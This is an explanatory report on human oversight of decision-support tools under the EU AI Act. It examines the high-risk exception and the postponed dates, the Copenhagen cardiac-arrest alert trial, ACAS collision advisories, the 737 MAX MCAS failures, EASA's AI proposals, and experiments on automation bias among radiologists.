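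Software that works after the decision has a better chance of qualifying for the exception. A program could compare the official's completed decisions with earlier ones on similar claims and flag the outliers for a colleague to review. The Commission says this review must be "meaningful and comprehensive" and cover the material behind the original decision. Article 14 sets no requirement this explicit for the person overseeing a high-risk system. If each file takes 20 minutes, the colleague could properly review three flagged claims an hour, and a program that flagged more than the office could review would fit the exception poorly.

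The test also misses some of a tool's influence, because the provider applies it before the sale and much of that influence depends on the workplace. An official with 7.5 minutes per file may follow the first internal guideline the reference tool lists. By the Commission's account, the tool has still not materially influenced the decision, because it did not evaluate the claim. Providers can apply the test without knowing the customer's caseload, but it leaves out the time pressure that makes people rely on the tool.

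A provider that uses the exception must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the database entry, removing, among other items, the summary of why the provider considers the system not high-risk. Outsiders will therefore find it harder to challenge a doubtful exemption. Authorities can still request the full assessment, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid them.

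### Profiling closes the exception

An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. The exception is for systems that do not affect the substance of a decision, and a profile is already a judgement about a person. Under Article 6(3), a provider therefore cannot avoid high-risk status by arguing that a particular profile has little influence.

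The housing tool profiles applicants because it estimates how badly each of them needs money. Most software that scores people also profiles them. According to the European Commission, sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a prediction or assessment. A customs system that uses a consignment's container number, route and method of payment to estimate whether the consignment breaks the rules does not profile people either, since it evaluates the goods.

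Profiling rules out the exception even when the people profiled are not those the decision affects. In another of the Commission's examples, an employer uses software to check for departures from its usual hiring decisions. That use could qualify for the exception, but the software also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. This is profiling, so the exception is unavailable even if the software never scores a candidate.

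### The dates after the AI Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. The Omnibus postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says that the new dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are published, so companies should not count on another extension.

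| Decision-support tool | High-risk rules apply from | If already on the market by then, with no significant design change |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III tool for private companies, such as recruitment software | 2 December 2027 | No deadline |
| Annex III tool for public authorities, such as the housing tool | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2030 |
| Annex I product under Section A, such as diagnostic software | 2 August 2028 | No deadline, or 2 August 2030 if intended for public authorities |

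Some tools fall under both annexes. They follow the conformity procedure in the product law, but the Omnibus sets no separate date for them, so their Annex III duties would presumably begin in December 2027.

### Tools already on the market

The third column of the table comes from Article 111(2). If a high-risk system is on the market or in service before the rules start, the Act's high-risk duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Under the Omnibus recitals, this test applies to a type and model, not to each copy. If a company sells its first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027, it can sell the same version to another employer in 2031, and neither the company nor that employer will have to comply with Article 14 or Article 26.

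The Omnibus does not define "significant change". Recital 177 of the Act equates it with a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. An older tool may never have had a conformity assessment, so a supplier that retrains its model every year may have little basis for judging whether the change is substantial. The rule may also discourage improvements, because a company that redesigned a confusing screen to make overrides easier would risk bringing the whole system under the Act.

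Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them. The housing office could thus use an older tool that is not subject to the Act's oversight rules for two years and eight months after those rules start to apply to new tools. The Act does not define "public authority", so it is unclear whether the 2030 deadline covers software intended for public hospitals. AI components of the EU's large shared databases for borders, visas and policing have until 31 December 2030 to comply if they were on the market before 2 August 2027. In the meantime, EU data protection law applies to any of these tools that process personal data. For most of them this is the GDPR, but police work and the EU's own institutions have separate rules.

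### Why lawmakers postponed the rules

In the recitals to the Omnibus, the European Union gives two main reasons for the delay. Technical standards were late, as were the national authorities and conformity arrangements needed to apply the rules, and keeping the original date would have significantly raised compliance costs. Lawmakers maintained that the changes would not reduce protection.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the Commission asked the European standards bodies in 2023 to deliver standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, when the others were still in preparation.

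Data protection authorities were less convinced by the proposal. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EDPS and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, raised concerns about how postponing the core high-risk rules would affect fundamental rights while AI was changing so quickly. The rule on older systems adds to that concern. If an Annex III tool intended for private companies first reaches the market during the extra 16 months, it can remain exempt as long as its design stays essentially the same. As a result, some of the people these companies assess will never get the Act's protection.

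The lack of standards also explains the delay better for providers than for deployers. Before building override controls, a provider may reasonably want to know how a regulator will test them, but a housing office does not need a technical standard to appoint a competent official and reduce that person's caseload. Lawmakers could have started deployers' duties earlier, although Article 26 relies partly on the provider's instructions, which the office would not have had at first.

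## Emergency calls: software that listens for cardiac arrest

When a person's heart stops, someone has to start chest compressions within minutes, and the emergency dispatcher is often the first person able to arrange this. The dispatcher must recognise the cardiac arrest from what a frightened caller says, send an ambulance, and talk the caller through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Of all the uses listed in Annex III, this is the clearest case of time pressure. Researchers in Copenhagen have tested a decision-support tool for these calls in a randomised trial, so there is evidence on both how accurate the alerts are and how dispatchers respond to them.

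### What point 5(d) covers

Point 5(d) of Annex III covers AI systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, prioritise their dispatch, or triage emergency patients. *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* (2024), a post by the European Emergency Number Association, describes the resulting obligations as "relatively light". On human oversight, it mentions only the provider's part, human-machine interfaces.

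According to the European Commission's *Essential Services* page, software that listens to a call for signs of a life-threatening emergency, and so helps the call-taker classify it, is high-risk. So is software that listens to callers waiting in a queue and alerts the call-taker to the most urgent, even though the call-taker decides whom to answer first. The page treats software that only transcribes a call on a poor line and picks out keywords as outside point 5(d), because it does not evaluate the call. The difference between these products is small. One might highlight the words "not breathing" in a transcript while another adds "possible cardiac arrest", and a dispatcher in a hurry could react to both in the same way.

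A cardiac-arrest detector probably cannot use the exception in Article 6(3), since it evaluates a particular patient's health and so seems to count as profiling. It may also be a medical device. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, such a device is also high-risk under Annex I if product law requires an outside assessment. But elsewhere the guidelines seem to limit point 5(d) to triage systems that are not medical devices, so it is unclear whether the oversight duties for such a detector would start in December 2027 or August 2028. If a public emergency service already uses the software by then, it could have until August 2030 to comply.

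### Recorded calls from 2014

The Danish company Corti built the Copenhagen software. One model transcribes the call, and another estimates from the text how likely a cardiac arrest is. Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, tested it on recordings of 108,607 emergency calls from 2014. Of these, 918 concerned a cardiac arrest in which nobody had started CPR before the call.

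The software recognised 772 of the arrests (84.1%), while the dispatchers who took the calls had recognised 665 (72.4%). It was also faster, with a median time of 44 seconds compared with 54 for the dispatchers. It caught 117 arrests that the dispatchers had missed, and the dispatchers caught only 10 that the software missed. Both missed the remaining 136. However, the software raised more false alarms, wrongly flagging 2.7% of the other calls, compared with 1.2% for the dispatchers.

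Dispatchers missed some arrests because they had not asked whether the patient was conscious, or because the caller could not get to the patient. They had not asked about consciousness in 13% of the arrests that only the software detected, compared with 4% of those that dispatchers recognised.

The test favoured the software. It produced its result at the end of each recording, which is too late to help a real dispatcher, and nobody had to decide whether to believe it. The researchers recommended a randomised trial and suggested using the alert to prompt the dispatcher to ask about breathing and consciousness.

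### The randomised trial

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, reported on live calls in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019. The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics with six weeks of training in handling emergency calls. The software recalculated the probability of an arrest every second, and when it crossed a threshold, a random-number program determined whether the dispatcher saw an alert. The alert appeared prominently on the main screen. It read "Suspect cardiac arrest", according to Veeva's *Machine learning assisted recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*, a copy of the trial's registry entry.

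Dispatchers could ignore the alert. If they heeded it, their instructions were to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately.

The software raised 5,847 alarms in 169,049 calls. After excluding false alarms and calls that did not fit the study design, such as repeat calls about the same patient, the researchers compared 654 confirmed cardiac arrests.

| Outcome | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
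|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Mean time until the software's alarm | 83 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Mean time until the dispatcher recognised the arrest | 103 seconds | 102 seconds |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Mean time until CPR instructions | 151 seconds | 149 seconds |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised the arrest 20 seconds after it appeared, and the others did so 22 seconds after it would have appeared. The alert seems to have made almost no difference to how quickly they recognised an arrest.

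The recognition rates are weaker evidence. The researchers designed the trial to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without the alert already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so an improvement that large was impossible. Their rate was high partly because the trial counted only arrests that the software had detected, which tend to be easier for dispatchers to recognise too. In the 2014 recordings, dispatchers had recognised 85% of the arrests that the software detected. The same dispatchers also handled calls with and without alerts, and may have learned from the alerts. The trial could therefore have missed a smaller benefit, though it probably would not have missed a large gain in speed.

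### How many alarms are right

Suppose a call centre receives 100,000 calls, 1% of them about a cardiac arrest. Its software detects 85% of the arrests and wrongly flags 3% of the other calls. It raises 850 correct alarms and 2,970 false ones (3% of 99,000), so about 22% of its alarms are correct. It misses the other 150 arrests.

The figure is low mostly because cardiac arrests are rare. If one call in ten concerned an arrest, 76% of the same software's alerts would be correct.

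The real figures are close to those in the example. In the 2014 recordings, 21% of the software's alarms were right. During the trial period, when arrests made up only 0.7% of calls, 17.8% were right. The dispatchers' suspicions were right 56% of the time, but they recognised 77.5% of the arrests in that period, while the software recognised 85.0%.

The trial assigned 2,581 alerts to the group that saw them, a manageable five or so a day for the whole centre. But because about 82% of alerts were false, a dispatcher who had seen five had about a 37% chance (0.82⁵) of having seen only false ones. That dispatcher could reasonably conclude that the software was useless.

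If an alarm raises the probability of cardiac arrest from 1% to 22%, the patient needs attention at once, even though most such alarms are false. Responding to the false alarms would also have added fewer dispatches than their number suggests. Across both groups, dispatchers had already sent a full cardiac-arrest response to nearly two-thirds of the false-alarm calls, presumably because many of those patients seemed very ill. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that obeying every alarm would have added 1,519 ambulance dispatches (2.7%) and led to the recognition of 54 more arrests.

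That is about 28 extra dispatches for each additional arrest detected. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of those patients would survive and what else the crews would have been doing. The trial's outcomes did not include survival.

### What has happened since

The Copenhagen studies tested software that is now several years old, and there is little newer evidence. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, searched for studies published between January 2021 and August 2026 and found 18. Only two were randomised trials, and only the Copenhagen one was about recognising cardiac arrest. The reviewers had some concerns about its risk of bias.

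The other trial tested software that helped dispatchers decide which patients should get an ambulance first when there weren't enough for everyone. Dispatchers who used it prioritised correctly in 68.3% of cases, compared with 62.5% for those without it. The result was only just statistically significant, and Lee and colleagues rated the trial's risk of bias as high.

Two other studies in the review examined cardiac-arrest software after services had started using it. In Sweden, software recognised 86% of arrests, at a median of 72 seconds compared with 94 seconds for dispatchers. A 2023 analysis of the Copenhagen software's errors found that 17.1% of its alarms were correct, so false alarms were still a problem. The arrests it missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, callers who reported normal breathing, or language barriers.

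Earlier pilots also took place elsewhere. EENA's *Detecting out of hospital cardiac arrest using artificial intelligence* describes tests of Corti's software in two countries, one of them France, in 2018 and 2019. CORDIS's *Artificial intelligence detects cardiac arrest in emergency calls*, a page from the EU's research information service, mentions a pilot in Seattle and says that each use of the software helps to fine-tune it. If so, a dispatcher's knowledge of its limits could slowly go out of date.

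Research has since moved towards other conditions and large language models. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, June 2026) is an exploratory evaluation of a Norwegian model for recognising strokes. In one study reviewed by Lee and colleagues, the language model GPT-4o Mini chose the most urgent of several ambulance requests. It agreed with paramedics in 76.5% of the scenarios, and in 93.8% of those where the paramedics were unanimous. These were written scenarios with no caller on the line, so they cannot show how dispatchers would treat the model's advice. Lee and colleagues conclude that AI is still far from routine use in emergency dispatch, though their review excluded conference papers and preprints and may have missed recent work.

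Better models could still help dispatchers, mainly by raising fewer false alarms. If the software in the example wrongly flagged 0.5% of ordinary calls instead of 3%, about 63% of its alarms would be correct, and dispatchers would have much better reason to trust them.

### The five abilities in mid-call

The dispatcher uses the software and, unless the emergency service appoints somebody else, is probably also its overseer. In the trial, dispatchers who recognised an arrest did so about 20 seconds after the alert, and during that time they were also talking to the caller. The table applies the five abilities in Article 14(4) to that situation.

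| Ability | During the call | Before the shift or in later review |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor the software | See whether it is running | Learn which calls it tends to miss; compare its alarms with confirmed arrests |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Keep to the usual questions when no alert appears | Practise on calls where the software is wrong |
| (c) Interpret the output | Treat the alert as a reason to check breathing again | Learn that about one alert in five is right |
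| (d) Disregard or override it | Carry on with the call | Examine the alerts that dispatchers did not follow |
| (e) Intervene or stop the system | Little beyond disregarding it | Agree who may switch it off, and when |

The power to disregard the alert is the only one a dispatcher can fully use within seconds. It needs no special design, because the dispatcher can disregard an alert by not acting on it. Using this power well depends on knowledge the dispatcher must have before the call comes in.

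Of the oversight abilities, monitoring depends most on the interface. In the trial, the software processed only about three-quarters of calls because its servers were overloaded. Dispatchers did not know whether it was running during a call unless an alert appeared. This was sensible in an experiment but would be a serious fault in ordinary use, because when a server failed, a dispatcher could take the lack of an alert as a sign that the patient was not in cardiac arrest. A simple indicator showing whether the software is running would solve this. The outages suggest that stopping the software is safe, since dispatchers can fall back on their normal protocol.

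Helping dispatchers interpret the software's output is harder. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the Copenhagen software gave no explanation of its predictions. A dispatcher could hardly study one during a call. Showing the words that triggered the alert might help. So might a confidence score of the kind the EDPS recommends, if the dispatcher already knew how to read it. Article 14 sets no minimum time for taking in an output, but the draft European standard on human oversight has a clause on reaction time.

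Later review can be unusually thorough for this kind of tool. Emergency services record their calls, and Denmark keeps a national register of cardiac arrests, so Copenhagen could count the arrests that the software missed and those that dispatchers missed. For the trial, trained evaluators also reviewed the calls in which the software had detected a real arrest. They noted when the dispatcher recognised the arrest and began CPR instructions, without knowing which dispatchers had seen an alert. A service could assign such reviews to a supervisor, like the team leader in the housing office, who could find out whether dispatchers need different training or the software needs a different threshold.

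### Ignoring a correct alert

In 22 of the 318 arrests where the dispatcher saw a correct alert, the dispatcher still did not recognise the arrest. Article 14(4)(b) mentions over-reliance on a system's output, but nothing in Article 14 mentions the failure to act on correct output. These 22 cases could even be evidence that the system complies with the article, since the dispatchers were evidently free to depart from its output.

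There is a case for the omission. Article 14 covers risks from the AI system, and a patient whose dispatcher ignores a correct alert is no worse off than if the centre had never bought the software. Lawmakers also had good reason to worry more about people who follow a wrong output, because the system then causes harm that would not otherwise have happened.

But the argument holds only while the centre's other safeguards stay the same. If a service cut back its dispatchers' training because it relied on the software to catch arrests, ignored alerts could leave patients worse off. And if oversight is supposed to reduce risks to health, it seems odd to count only one of the two ways a dispatcher can misjudge an alert. Points (a) and (c) partly address this, because a dispatcher who knew how often the software was right, and understood that an alert can be worth checking even when most alerts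 are wrong, would be less likely to dismiss one.

The trial does not show why the dispatchers missed those 22 arrests. Some may not have noticed the alert. Others may have checked and received a misleading answer from the caller, in which case they did exercise judgment. Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and say they should have given the dispatchers more education about the software.

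The protocol may also have contributed, because it required dispatchers who heeded an alert to send a full response immediately, even though about four in five alerts were wrong. With the flag that the researchers had proposed in 2019, a dispatcher could instead ask again whether the patient is breathing normally, which takes a few seconds and makes sense when the probability of cardiac arrest is 22%. No trial seems to have compared the two protocols.

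Distrust of AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since dispatchers can also under-use tools that involve no prediction. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Study reveals major differences in emergency dispatch of community first responders*, reports that dispatchers in the same Danish region alerted nearby volunteers in only 57% of eligible cases. The findings have since led to changes meant to make the system more consistent. Busy dispatchers may skip an extra step. Fredman and Byrsell, in *From manual routines to life-saving automation*, describe how Sweden's emergency call operator, SOS Alarm, has automated repetitive parts of dispatch, partly to reduce the mental load on dispatchers. They work for a supplier and for SOS Alarm, so they are not neutral, but automating these tasks at least gives dispatchers some time back.

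Training dispatchers to follow alerts more often could lead them to rely on the software. They might then take the absence of an alert as reassurance, much as clinicians in experiments have followed wrong advice. In the example, 150 of the 1,000 arrests produce no alert. The software also tends to miss arrests when the caller says the patient is breathing normally, which can mislead dispatchers too. A service that trains its staff to heed alerts should therefore check whether they still recognise arrests without an alert as often as before.

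## Collision warnings in the cockpit

Under European law, a pilot who receives an instruction from the airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS) must normally follow it, even when an air traffic controller has ordered the opposite, whereas a dispatcher may ignore a cardiac-arrest alert. ACAS is a decision-support tool because, in most aircraft, it only advises and the pilot flies the manoeuvre. Engineers wrote its logic without machine learning, so it probably falls outside the Act's definition of an AI system. It is still a useful contrast to Article 14 because pilots have a legal duty to follow its advice.

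### From first warning to manoeuvre

Airliners carry ACAS II, usually in a version called TCAS II, which works independently of equipment on the ground. About once a second it sends a radio signal to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. It calculates the distance from the delay before each reply, and the closing speed from the change in distance between replies. Dividing distance by closing speed gives roughly the time until the aircraft are closest.

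Suppose two airliners at the same cruising altitude approach each other at a combined 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile per second. At 12 nautical miles, 48 seconds before they would meet, both crews receive a traffic advisory, which prompts them to look for the other aircraft and get ready. At 8.75 nautical miles, with 35 seconds left, they receive a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend. The *ACAS II Bulletin* (2016) gives nominal warning times of 20 to 48 seconds for traffic advisories and 15 to 35 seconds for resolution advisories, with shorter times at low altitude.

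If both aircraft have ACAS II, the two units coordinate over a data link so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The designers assume that a pilot starts to respond within about five seconds. A typical advisory calls for 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. Over the remaining 30 seconds each aircraft would climb or descend about 750 feet, so they would pass about 1,500 feet apart, or slightly less because neither reaches that rate immediately. If both descended at the same rate, they would stay level with each other.

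### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a DHL Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev 154 carrying dozens of schoolchildren were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet above southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The German accident investigators' 2004 report describes the sequence of events.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
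|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews received a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller told the Tupolev crew to descend quickly because of crossing traffic |
| 36 | ACAS issued a climb advisory in the Tupolev and a descend advisory in the Boeing; the Boeing crew began to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeated the instruction to the Tupolev crew, who were descending |
| 22 | ACAS issued an advisory to the Boeing crew to descend faster |
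| 13 | The Boeing crew told the controller that they were descending on an ACAS advisory |
| 8 | ACAS issued an advisory to the Tupolev crew to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. In the Tupolev cockpit, a co-pilot had pointed out that the advisory was to climb. The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down.

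The controller's instruction was reasonable in itself. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The climb advisory would also have worked if the Tupolev crew had followed it. The planes collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed ACAS. The controller could not have known this in time, since ACAS sent the advisories only to the cockpits. The controller was also working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled part of the ground-based warning system.

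The investigators criticised the late instruction, the Tupolev's descent against the advisory, and the rules. The Tupolev's operations manual treated the controller's instructions as a main means of avoiding collisions and ACAS as an additional aid. International rules did not make clear which had priority.

Other crews have faced the same conflict. David Learmount describes in FlightGlobal a near miss in which a controller told a Boeing 767 crew to climb immediately, just before ACAS issued a descend advisory. The 767 and an Airbus A319 passed 400 feet apart vertically and half a kilometre apart horizontally.

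### The duty to follow

The EU's rules of the air, in Regulation 923/2012, now give ACAS priority over the controller. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) publishes its copy of the rule as *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*. Pilots must immediately follow the advisory as indicated, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction to manoeuvre, "unless doing so would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft". *ACAS*, a guidance page for controllers that cites Überlingen, adds that crews should not manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. It also warns that aircraft may climb or descend without notice and that pilots may report the advisory late, because flying comes first.

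The exception covers danger to the aircraft, such as an imminent stall or high ground below. A pilot cannot use it merely because they prefer the controller's plan. Even seeing the other aircraft is a doubtful reason to depart from the advisory. In a safety bulletin, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) told manufacturers to make sure their flight manuals give no credit to sightings that may contradict the advisory. In an earlier version, EASA warned that crews could read existing guidance as "authorisation to disregard" an advisory, although manoeuvring by eye may not always avoid the other aircraft.

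Under Article 14(4)(d) of the AI Act, by contrast, a provider must enable the overseer to disregard or override the output. The two rules are not strictly incompatible, since Article 14 covers what the system must allow and the rules of the air cover what the pilot should do. The pilot remains in control, and IATA, the airlines' trade association, tells crews to disengage the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre themselves. But the AI Act treats the freedom to deviate from the output as a safeguard, while the aviation rule treats most deviations as a hazard.

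Crews also have limited freedom to switch ACAS off. They must keep it in a mode that produces resolution advisories, unless the approved list of permitted equipment faults allows otherwise, or an abnormal procedure or the aircraft's reduced performance requires traffic advisories only. The CAA's *SERA.3201 General* nevertheless states that nothing in the rules relieves the pilot-in-command of the duty to take whatever action will best avert a collision, including manoeuvres based on ACAS advisories.

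### Why deference makes sense here

ACAS has a narrow task with measurable inputs, distance and altitude, so engineers can test its logic against huge numbers of simulated encounters before any crew depends on it. The Copenhagen software had to infer a cardiac arrest from a caller's words, and about four in five of its alerts were wrong. ACAS also issues unnecessary advisories, such as when an aircraft climbs rapidly towards an altitude just below another's. To reduce these, IATA recommends limiting vertical speed to 1,500 feet a minute within 1,000 feet of the assigned altitude, where this is safe and practical. Following an unnecessary advisory usually changes the aircraft's altitude by a few hundred feet, while ignoring a necessary one can kill everyone on board.

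Coordination is the more unusual reason for crews to follow their advisories. ACAS chooses the two crews' manoeuvres together, so a crew that departs from its advisory also undermines the other crew's manoeuvre. Few decision-support tools work like this. If the housing official ignores a ranking, that does not make another official's correct decision dangerous. The need for coordination therefore gives little support to a duty to follow software in a hospital or a benefits office, even software that is usually right.

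Deference also depends on preparation. Pilots practise responding to advisories in simulators, so they don't have to work out what one means in 15 seconds. IATA asks airlines to make sure pilots understand the risks of an improper response, to analyse reported events and give feedback, and to monitor advisories in recorded flight data. Most human oversight of ACAS takes place through this training and review. During an encounter, the pilot's main contribution is to notice the rare case in which the manoeuvre would endanger the aircraft.

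One could object that if pilots must obey the advisory, the autopilot might as well fly it. Some Airbus aircraft can do this while the pilots watch. In Baum and Laux's terms, this moves the pilots from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they can still intervene if the manoeuvre is unsafe.

### The 737 MAX and Bainbridge's ironies

The Boeing 737 MAX accidents are a warning against extending this deference to automation that lacks those safeguards. The aircraft's Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the horizontal stabiliser without asking the pilots, so it was not a decision-support tool. It pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing let MCAS act on a single sensor and left it out of the pilots' manuals.

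On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, a faulty reading triggered MCAS repeatedly. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, and the aircraft crashed soon afterwards. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the crew cut the electric power to the stabiliser, as Boeing had advised after the first crash. The aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the stabiliser by hand, and MCAS acted again after they restored the power. The two crashes killed 346 people.

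Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted activation within about four seconds. American investigators found that its simulator tests had not reproduced the many alerts that a failed sensor would set off at once. Pilots had an override, but Boeing was wrong about how they would respond. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the pilots had some causal power but too little epistemic access, and at high speed even their causal power was limited.

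The EDPS uses the case to criticise the belief that people and machines naturally complement each other. Boeing expected MCAS to handle structured tasks and pilots to handle the nuanced ones, but limited transparency and poor training left pilots struggling to override it. The EDPS also speaks of over-reliance on automation, which describes the design better than the pilots, who were trying to override the system.

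Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*, explains why such a division of labour tends to fail. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which mostly means monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. When a system rarely goes wrong, even motivated people cannot keep their attention on it for much more than half an hour. Taking over is hard because skills fade without practice and an operator who has only been watching knows less about the current state of the process. The failure is also likely to be unusual, so the operator needs more skill than before. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which seldom needs a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

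Bainbridge's paradox about asking experts to check a tool meant to outperform them also applies to ACAS, because a crew cannot check its calculations in the time available. The aviation rule allows for this limit by requiring the pilot to judge only whether the manoeuvre is dangerous, which can be done in seconds, and not whether it is the best one.

### How Article 14 enters aviation law

Even if a future collision-avoidance system counted as AI, Article 14 would not apply to it directly, because civil aviation is in Section B of Annex I. Under Article 2(2), as amended by the AI Omnibus, only Article 6(1), Article 60a on real-world testing and Articles 102 to 112 apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. The rules on regulatory sandboxes also apply, but only once the relevant product law has incorporated the high-risk requirements.

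Article 108 links the AI Act to aviation law by amending the EU's basic aviation regulation, Regulation 2018/1139 (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu). When the European Commission adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which include Article 14. Article 26 is in Section 3, so Article 108 does not bring in its duty to give overseers competence, authority and support. Airlines' own rules on crew training partly fill the gap.

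The original Article 108 missed several parts of aviation law. The Omnibus added the same duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, covering areas such as air operations and aerodromes. The recitals call this a technical correction and say that the Commission should respect the sector's specific features and existing certification arrangements. The duty has applied since 27 July 2026, well before the high-risk rules start elsewhere. It is fairly weak, because the Commission need only take the relevant AI Act requirements into account, whereas for machinery the Omnibus requires new rules to ensure that they "are reflected".

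### EASA's proposals

On 10 November 2025 EASA published a first set of proposed AI specifications, which it describes as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act. They are not yet binding. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency had yet to respond to the public comments, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

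EASA's approach to human oversight is more practical than Article 14. In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, it calls for a "clear and workable human role", including training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery, and states that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask whether the expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, which would have been a useful question to ask about MCAS.

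According to the same paper, a tool whose output somebody fully and independently verifies may need no formal qualification, whereas a tool that people rely on without such checks should meet standards that match the risk. Similar reasoning justifies following ACAS. Article 14 also ties oversight to risk, but it does not require a system to be more reliable when people have less time to check its output.

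EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1 the system assists a person who decides, at Level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it can operate with little or no human intervention in real time. ACAS is not AI, but when the pilot flies the manoeuvre it would resemble Level 1. The pilot has far less discretion than that level implies, though. Because the scale is based on who carries out the action, it could understate the influence of advice that people have to follow. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, said that people must remain the sole decision-making authority and warned against giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. A flight-training manager quoted in the same article said that EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for Level 2 systems or for Level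 3 systems that people can override.

*EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller, 2025) lists de-skilling, one of Bainbridge's concerns, among the ethics objectives that the agency relates to the AI Act. It places over-reliance under human factors.

In June 2026 EASA published a draft concept paper that extends its guidance to Level 3 systems, where the person may be remote or absent. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary, the draft proposes two forms of oversight intended to satisfy Article 14. Under remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert, which is close to the role Bainbridge thought people were worst prepared for. Under delegated oversight, an independent technical system emulates a watchful human. This is hard to reconcile with Article 14's requirement that natural persons be able to oversee the system, but the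 Commission may be able to accept it, since in aviation it only has to take the article into account.

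## Doctors using AI advice on images and sepsis

Doctors are free to disagree with software that marks a scan as suspicious or warns that a patient may have sepsis, whereas pilots must normally follow a collision advisory. Article 14 of the AI Act treats the doctor's freedom to disagree as a safeguard, but it protects patients only if doctors notice when the advice is wrong. Researchers have tested this by giving doctors bad advice and counting how many follow it. These experiments are directly relevant to Article 14(4)(b), which requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias.

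### Wrong advice on mammograms

Radiologists grade mammograms on a scale called BI-RADS, according to how suspicious the breast tissue looks. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

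| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misgraded more than half of the images when the suggestion was wrong. The table somewhat exaggerates the harm, because correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the middle column. A fairer comparison would be with the same radiologists grading the same images without advice.

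It is also unclear how far the result applies to hospitals. The simulated product was wrong on 30% of the 40 images, and a real product with that error rate would probably lose its users' trust. But a product that is nearly always right gives radiologists more reason to relax, so they might catch an even smaller share of its mistakes.

### Ten seconds per slide

Pathologists often estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample. Some genetic tests are reliable only above a certain percentage, such as 25% for direct DNA sequencing. If a pathologist wrongly puts a sample above the threshold, doctors may trust an unreliable test result and choose the wrong treatment.

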